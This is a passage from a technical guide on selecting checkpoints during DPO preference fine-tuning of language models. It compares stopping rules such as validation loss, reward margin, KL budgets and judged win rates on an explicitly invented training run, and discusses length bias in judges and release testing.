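| 400 | 56.5% | 55.3% |
| 600 | 57.3% | 57.7% |
| 800 | 59.3% | 57.4% |
| 1,000 | 55.7% | 56.5% |
| 1,200 | 54.5% | 54.4% |
| 1,400 | 53.0% | – |

Statisticians often choose the simplest model whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. The equivalent for checkpoints is to keep the earliest one whose win rate is within one standard error of the highest. The highest win rate here is 59.3% with a standard error of 3.1 points, so any checkpoint above 56.2% qualifies and the developer keeps update 400. The paired standard error is a better measure of how close two checkpoints are. If it is 2.5 points, the limit rises to 56.8% and the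 developer keeps update 600.

This rule is based on the assumption that an earlier checkpoint is preferable when the scores can't separate the two, for example because it has moved less from the reference model. That makes sense if further training risks overoptimization. But if quality is still rising slowly, following the rule means missing a real improvement, and a larger one when there are fewer prompts. With 50 prompts, the standard error is about 7 points, so almost any checkpoint might qualify.

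**Smoothing over neighbours.** Update 600 has the highest three-checkpoint average, because the high score at 800 is next to a weak one. Smoothing relies on quality changing little between saves. If a true peak of 60% lies between two checkpoints at 54%, the average at the peak is only 56%, so smoothing can hide a short peak.

In an example from Wang, two training runs that started from the same checkpoint differed by 1.7 standard errors on 500 software problems. Averaging each run's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. This is an increase by a factor of about 2.1, close to the maximum of √5 (about 2.24) possible from averaging five independent errors.

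*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller benefit in pretraining from averaging the scores of each model's last few checkpoints. With averaging, small models correctly predicted which of two datasets would produce the better large model 71.3% of the time, up from 68.9%, on the average of 30 benchmarks. Smoothed scores from partly finished runs also predicted the final ranking better at almost every stage of training.

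Judging 15 checkpoints on 200 prompts in both presentation orders takes 6,000 calls. The developer could use the same number of calls to screen in stages, judging all 15 on 100 prompts and then the best five on 300 new ones. If V is 0.25, the paired standard error is 5 points in the first round and 2.9 in the second, compared with 3.5 for a single round of 200 prompts.

The first round only needs to remove clearly weak checkpoints. At 100 prompts, a checkpoint that is truly 5 points better than another still scores lower 16% of the time, so keeping only the top two would be risky. The second round should use its own scores alone, since the finalists' first-round scores are too high on average.

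Research on choosing prompts for language models supports keeping several finalists. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that prompt rankings still varied noticeably between random samples of 200 examples. Even rankings that were similar overall didn't always put the same prompt first.

*Robust Checkpoint Selection for Multimodal LLMs via Multi-Stage Evaluation and Stability-Aware Ranking* (Xu, Li and Salas, 2026) tested a staged procedure on models that answer questions about images. A judge first scores each checkpoint's responses separately, then ranks the responses of four to six checkpoints side by side, and finally compares the closest candidates in pairs. People check the cases that remain uncertain.

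To measure stability, Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew 500 to 800 of about 2,400 examples and ranked the checkpoints on each subset. The consistency of the top choice was 0.38 with separate scores, 0.82 with side-by-side ranking and 0.89 with the final pairwise comparisons. Removing images with unreadable text reduced the share of checkpoint pairs that changed order from 32.5% to 11.2%.

These figures probably overstate the reliability of the choice, because the random subsets share many examples and are more likely to agree on a winner when only a few candidates remain. A stable ranking can also be wrong if the judge is biased. Developers can still easily run the same basic check by drawing 253 prompts with replacement from their 253 selection prompts, finding the winning checkpoint, and repeating this a thousand times. If the leading checkpoint wins only 30% of the draws, the choice between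 it and several other candidates is close to random.

Noise can also trigger a patience rule too early, which is another reason to choose a checkpoint after the run has finished. If seven checkpoints are equally good, there is a 5/7 chance (71%) that the highest score is among the first five, and a patience of two would then end the run by the seventh checkpoint.

### Differences between training seeds

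Training the same model again with another random seed changes the order of the data, and sometimes the initial values of newly added weights, so the new run may peak at a different update. This matters if a developer wants to reuse the best stopping point from an earlier run, but not if they keep a checkpoint from the run that was judged. The standard errors above don't include this variation, however many prompts the developer uses.

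Heineman and colleagues measured variation between seeds in pretraining by training 1-billion-parameter models with ten different initialisations and ten different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between seeds also tended to vary more between the last checkpoints of a single run, with an R² of 0.82 for initialisation and 0.86 for data order. Variation between late checkpoints can therefore indicate which measures are sensitive to the seed, without extra training runs. In a DPO run, however, some of that variation may be a real decline in quality.

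Seed variation can also be larger or smaller than the error from sampling questions. When Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed, one question-answering benchmark showed significant differences more often than expected by chance, and another showed them less often. A developer who wants to recommend a stopping point for future runs should repeat the training with at least two or three seeds and judge the same checkpoints in each. If the best checkpoint is at update 400 in one run and update 1,000 in another, judging more prompts won't make the recommendation more reliable.

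## The rules compared on one training run

Different rules can select very different checkpoints from the same DPO run. The table shows an invented run that makes one pass over its data with a low β, so the validation loss falls until the end, while the responses are best before the halfway point.

| Share of epoch | Validation loss | Reward margin | Chosen reward | KL (nats) | Win rate over the SFT model |
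|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 12.5% | 0.655 | 0.09 | +0.01 | 2 | 56% |
| 25% | 0.628 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 4 | 60% |
| 37.5% | 0.610 | 0.31 | −0.10 | 7 | 61% |
| 50% | 0.598 | 0.43 | −0.22 | 11 | 59% |
| 75% | 0.585 | 0.62 | −0.48 | 18 | 55% |
| 100% | 0.580 | 0.74 | −0.65 | 24 | 52% |

The win rates come from 500 selection prompts and are already corrected for length. To score the rules, we assume these are the true win rates.

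### What each rule keeps

| Rule | Checkpoint kept | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss | 100% | 52% |
| One full epoch | 100% | 52% |
| Last margin below 0.5 | 50% | 59% |
| Last positive chosen reward | 12.5% | 56% |
| KL budget of 5 nats | 25% | 60% |
| Highest win rate | 37.5% | 61% |
| Earliest win rate within one standard error of the highest | 25% | 60% |

Every validation loss is a new minimum, so choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss gives the same result as training for a full epoch. Between 37.5% of the epoch and the end, the loss falls by another 0.030 while the win rate falls by 9 points. If early stopping requires a minimum improvement, the stopping point depends on the threshold. With a patience of one evaluation, a threshold of 0.02 ends the run at 37.5%, 0.015 ends it at 50%, and 0.01 lets it finish. A developer who evaluated only the last checkpoint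 would see a win rate of 52%, with a standard error of 2.2 points, and might conclude that DPO hadn't improved the model.

The margin passes 0.5 between 50% and 75% of the epoch. Keeping the last checkpoint below that threshold gives a win rate of 59%, but keeping the first one above it gives 55%. A threshold of 1.0 would never stop the run.

The chosen-reward rule depends on the difference between +0.01 and −0.02, which could easily be noise. With a tolerance of 0.05, the rule would keep the checkpoint at 25% instead. The brief rise in chosen reward before the decline is realistic. *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, found the same pattern under standard DPO, with a marked fall after step 1,000. But the chosen reward there was still about +2 after the fall, so a rule that stops training at a negative value would not have ended that run.

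A budget of 5 nats allows the checkpoint at 25%, with a KL of 4, and excludes the one at 37.5%, with a KL of 7. Fitting the logarithmic curve to the six trained checkpoints puts the peak at about 4.2 nats, and fitting a quadratic in √KL puts it at about 6.6. Using either value as the budget would also select the checkpoint at 25%.

Judging the six trained checkpoints in both presentation orders takes 6 × 500 × 2 = 6,000 calls. The highest win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so every checkpoint above 58.8% is within one standard error of it. The earliest of these is at 25% of the epoch. Its win rate is one point lower than the best checkpoint's, and it has moved 4 nats from the reference model instead of 7.

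### If the loss reaches its minimum early

Suppose instead that the run makes several passes over its data and the percentages are shares of the whole run. The margin, chosen reward and KL stay the same, but the loss and win rate change.

| | 0% | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.693 | 0.640 | 0.622 | 0.630 | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.700 |
| Win rate | 50% | 54% | 57% | 59% | 61% | 63% | 64% |

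The lowest loss now selects the checkpoint 25% of the way through the run, which wins 57% of the time, and a patience of two would end the run at the halfway point. The last checkpoint wins 64% of the time. The margin rule gives a win rate of 61%, the KL budget 57% and the chosen-reward rule 54%, because all three stop near the point where the original run peaked.

*Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar case in SFT. Three models trained on different versions of the data all had their lowest validation loss near step 600. One was also most accurate there, but the other two were most accurate at step 1,396, the end of the run. For DPO, the team saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and chose among them by accuracy on development tasks instead of loss.

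If the best checkpoint comes at the very end, that also suggests the run was too short. Mahadik and colleagues advise extending the search when the best learning rate or β is at the edge of the tested range, and the same reasoning applies to run length.

### If the judge rewards length

We now return to the original run but leave out the length correction. Suppose the responses grow to two and a half times the length of the SFT model's, and the judge favours length with a coefficient of 0.8 in the logistic regression.

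| | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length relative to the SFT model | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Uncorrected win rate | 57% | 62% | 64% | 65% | 68% | 69% |
| Corrected win rate | 56% | 60% | 61% | 59% | 55% | 52% |

The uncorrected win rate rises throughout the run, so the developer keeps the last checkpoint and sees no sign of overoptimization. The one-standard-error rule hardly helps, because it only moves the choice back to the checkpoint at 75%. Using more prompts would make the developer more confident in the wrong checkpoint.

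The pattern is plausible for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work in which responses kept getting longer during training while the true win rate stopped improving. The simplest safeguard is to plot average response length beside the win rate and be suspicious when both rise.

### If the KL budget came from another model

A budget of 20 nats, taken from a model that tolerates more drift, would keep the checkpoint at 75%, which has a win rate of 55%. A budget of 1.5 nats, taken from a task with very short responses, would rule out every trained checkpoint, leaving only the SFT model.

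When checkpoints are widely spaced, a modest error in the budget can lose much of the gain. On the fitted curve, halving the correct budget loses only about 5% of the gain. In this run, the best checkpoint is at 7 nats, so half the budget is 3.5 nats. That excludes the checkpoint at 4 nats and leaves the one at 2, which reduces the gain over the SFT model from 11 points to 6. Saving more checkpoints early in the run would avoid most of this loss.

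### The four families side by side

| Family | What it observes | Cost | What to calibrate first | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of epochs | How much data the model has seen | Nothing beyond training | The length, for the same model, data and learning rate | Training continues past the peak or ends before it |
| Thresholds on margin, accuracy or chosen reward | Probabilities of stored responses | A pass over the held-out pairs, which the trainer already makes | The threshold, for the same β, response length and starting model | The metric misses a decline in responses outside the pairs |
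| KL budget | How far the model's own responses have moved from the reference | A few hundred samples per checkpoint and a pass through two models | The budget, from judged checkpoints of a similar run | The budget is wrong for a new model, dataset or method |
| Judged samples | The quality of the model's responses, according to the judge | Samples, plus two judge calls per prompt and checkpoint | The judge's biases and the number of prompts | The judge rewards the wrong feature, or a lucky checkpoint wins |

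A developer needs judged checkpoints to set a threshold or a KL budget, so these rules save money only when the developer will run the same setup several times.

### No judge available

If some of the model's tasks have checkable answers, the developer should test the model on them at every checkpoint, since a program can score the answers without a judge. The logged rewards are a poor substitute for these tests. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* describes models whose accuracy at sorting financial queries into five categories fell by 30 points, mostly while the margin grew from 1 to 3. The final chosen reward was within 0.08 of zero in every run. A rule based on the chosen reward would have had almost no change to detect, because the training loss included an SFT term that holds up the probability of chosen responses.

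For open-ended responses, the procedure depends on what earlier work is available:

1. If a nearly identical run has a judged KL budget, apply it and round down.
2. If a recipe has a tested length for the same starting model and data, train for that length and keep the last checkpoint.
3. If neither exists, use a cautious learning rate and treat the choice of checkpoint as a guess. With a low β and a single pass, a checkpoint from between a quarter and half of the epoch is a reasonable one.
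4. In every case, read about 20 responses from the chosen checkpoint beside the SFT model's. This is enough to notice repetition, broken formatting or answers in the wrong language, though not a difference of a few points.

Growth in the KL can help identify a failing run. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stops a trial when the relative increase in KL exceeds a strict threshold for several steps in a row. In the invented run, the KL grows by 100%, 75%, 57%, 64% and 33% between successive trained checkpoints. The relative increase is largest while the responses are still improving, so this rule can't locate the peak.

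### A small judging budget

Spreading a few hundred judge calls over every checkpoint leaves too few prompts per checkpoint to tell the checkpoints apart. In the 75 SFT runs of *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, the best and worst checkpoints of a run typically differed by 3.5 points. With 50 prompts, the standard error of one checkpoint's win rate is about 7 points.

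It is better to ask one question that matters, which is whether an early checkpoint beats the last one. In the invented run, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the checkpoint at 25% would win 58% of its comparisons with the last checkpoint:

(0.60/0.40) ÷ (0.52/0.48) ≈ 1.38, and 1.38/(1 + 1.38) ≈ 0.58

Comparing the two checkpoints directly on 100 prompts, in both orders, takes 200 calls, and the better checkpoint wins about 95% of the time. Comparing each checkpoint with the SFT model on 100 prompts would be about as reliable but would take 400 calls.

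The developer can then use another 400 calls to compare the winner with the SFT model on 200 report prompts, which is enough to detect a true win rate of 60% about 80% of the time. Trying to determine whether the checkpoint at 25% or the one at 37.5% is better would be a waste, because reliably detecting a one-point difference takes nearly 20,000 prompts even with paired verdicts.

If the early checkpoint and the last one come out nearly equal, the early one is the safer choice.

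### A release decision

When real users will depend on the model, the developer should judge all the checkpoints and then test the chosen one more thoroughly:

1. Rank the checkpoints with at least two judges that had no part in labelling the training pairs, and apply the length correction and the one-standard-error rule.
2. Have people compare the leading candidates without knowing which is which, starting with the prompts on which the judges disagree.
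3. Run the chosen checkpoint, the last checkpoint and the SFT model on the report prompts.
4. Test the capabilities that users need, with the same numerical precision and prompt format as in deployment.
5. Release the checkpoint only if it beats the SFT model on the report prompts and has no unacceptable decline on the capability tests.

With 500 report prompts, a win rate of 60% has a 95% interval of about 56 to 64%, which is clearly above 50%. The last checkpoint's interval would be about 48 to 56%, so it would fail the final step.

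A small capability test may find no significant decline even when there is one. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* instead uses an equivalence test, which a model passes only if the 90% confidence interval for its change lies entirely within 5 points of zero. Extracting facts from filings passed, with an average change of −0.55 points. Writing tool calls failed, although the average drop was only 3.52 points, because the interval extended past the 5-point limit.

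For a release, only the lower end of the interval matters. If the true change is zero and 10% of the answers switch between right and wrong, about 250 questions give an 80% chance of showing that the decline is smaller than 5 points.

Strict scoring can also show a decline that isn't real. At one checkpoint in the same study, exact string matching put extraction accuracy at 61.6%. The model had started writing section names in another form, such as "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". Accepting both forms raised the accuracy to 98.8%. If another program will read the output, the developer should record the change of form as a separate problem.

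### When to redo the run

Sometimes no checkpoint is better than the SFT model, and the highest win rate can hide this. If all six trained checkpoints were exactly as good as the SFT model, the best of them would still score about 52 to 53% on 500 prompts by luck. If the chosen checkpoint doesn't clearly beat 50% on the report prompts, there isn't good evidence that DPO helped.

The rest of the log suggests what to change:

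- If the first saved checkpoint already loses to the SFT model and the KL is high, lower the learning rate or raise β.
- If the win rate stays near 50% and the KL hardly moves, raise the learning rate or train for longer.
- If the loss drops almost to zero early in the run, replace the rejected responses with harder ones.
- If the best checkpoint is the first one saved, lower the learning rate and save more often.

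*Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) gives an example of rejected responses that were too easy. The preference pairs came from medical exam questions, with a randomly chosen wrong option as the rejected response. For Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, the training loss fell to 0.066 and 0.030 near step 400 before rising again, and the models ended 8 and 14 points below their SFT versions. According to the paper, this happened because arbitrary wrong answers teach little to a model that already knows the subject. Training on the same kind of pair raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B, the weakest of the three models, from 57% to 64%.

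Changing other settings can make a method work when it seems to fail. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) tested DPO variants that also use ratings of the responses. For one variant, changing a single setting from 1 to 1/100 raised the win rate on AlpacaEval from 2.43% to 23.45%, compared with 15.11% for the SFT model. The paper says the opponent was the SFT model, but a model should win about half the time against itself, so these win rates were probably measured against the benchmark's standard opponent.

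Even a successful run may leave room for improvement. For the 4-billion-parameter model of Mahadik and colleagues, the best settings would beat the SFT checkpoint in an estimated 73.3% of comparisons, compared with 61% for the invented run. In their simulations of the search for settings, no algorithm did detectably better than random search when there was compute for about two full runs. With compute for about sixteen, one algorithm beat random search in all four versions of the simulation.

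If several reasonable settings fail, the problem is probably in the preference pairs, and the developer should check the labels and keep the SFT model in the meantime.
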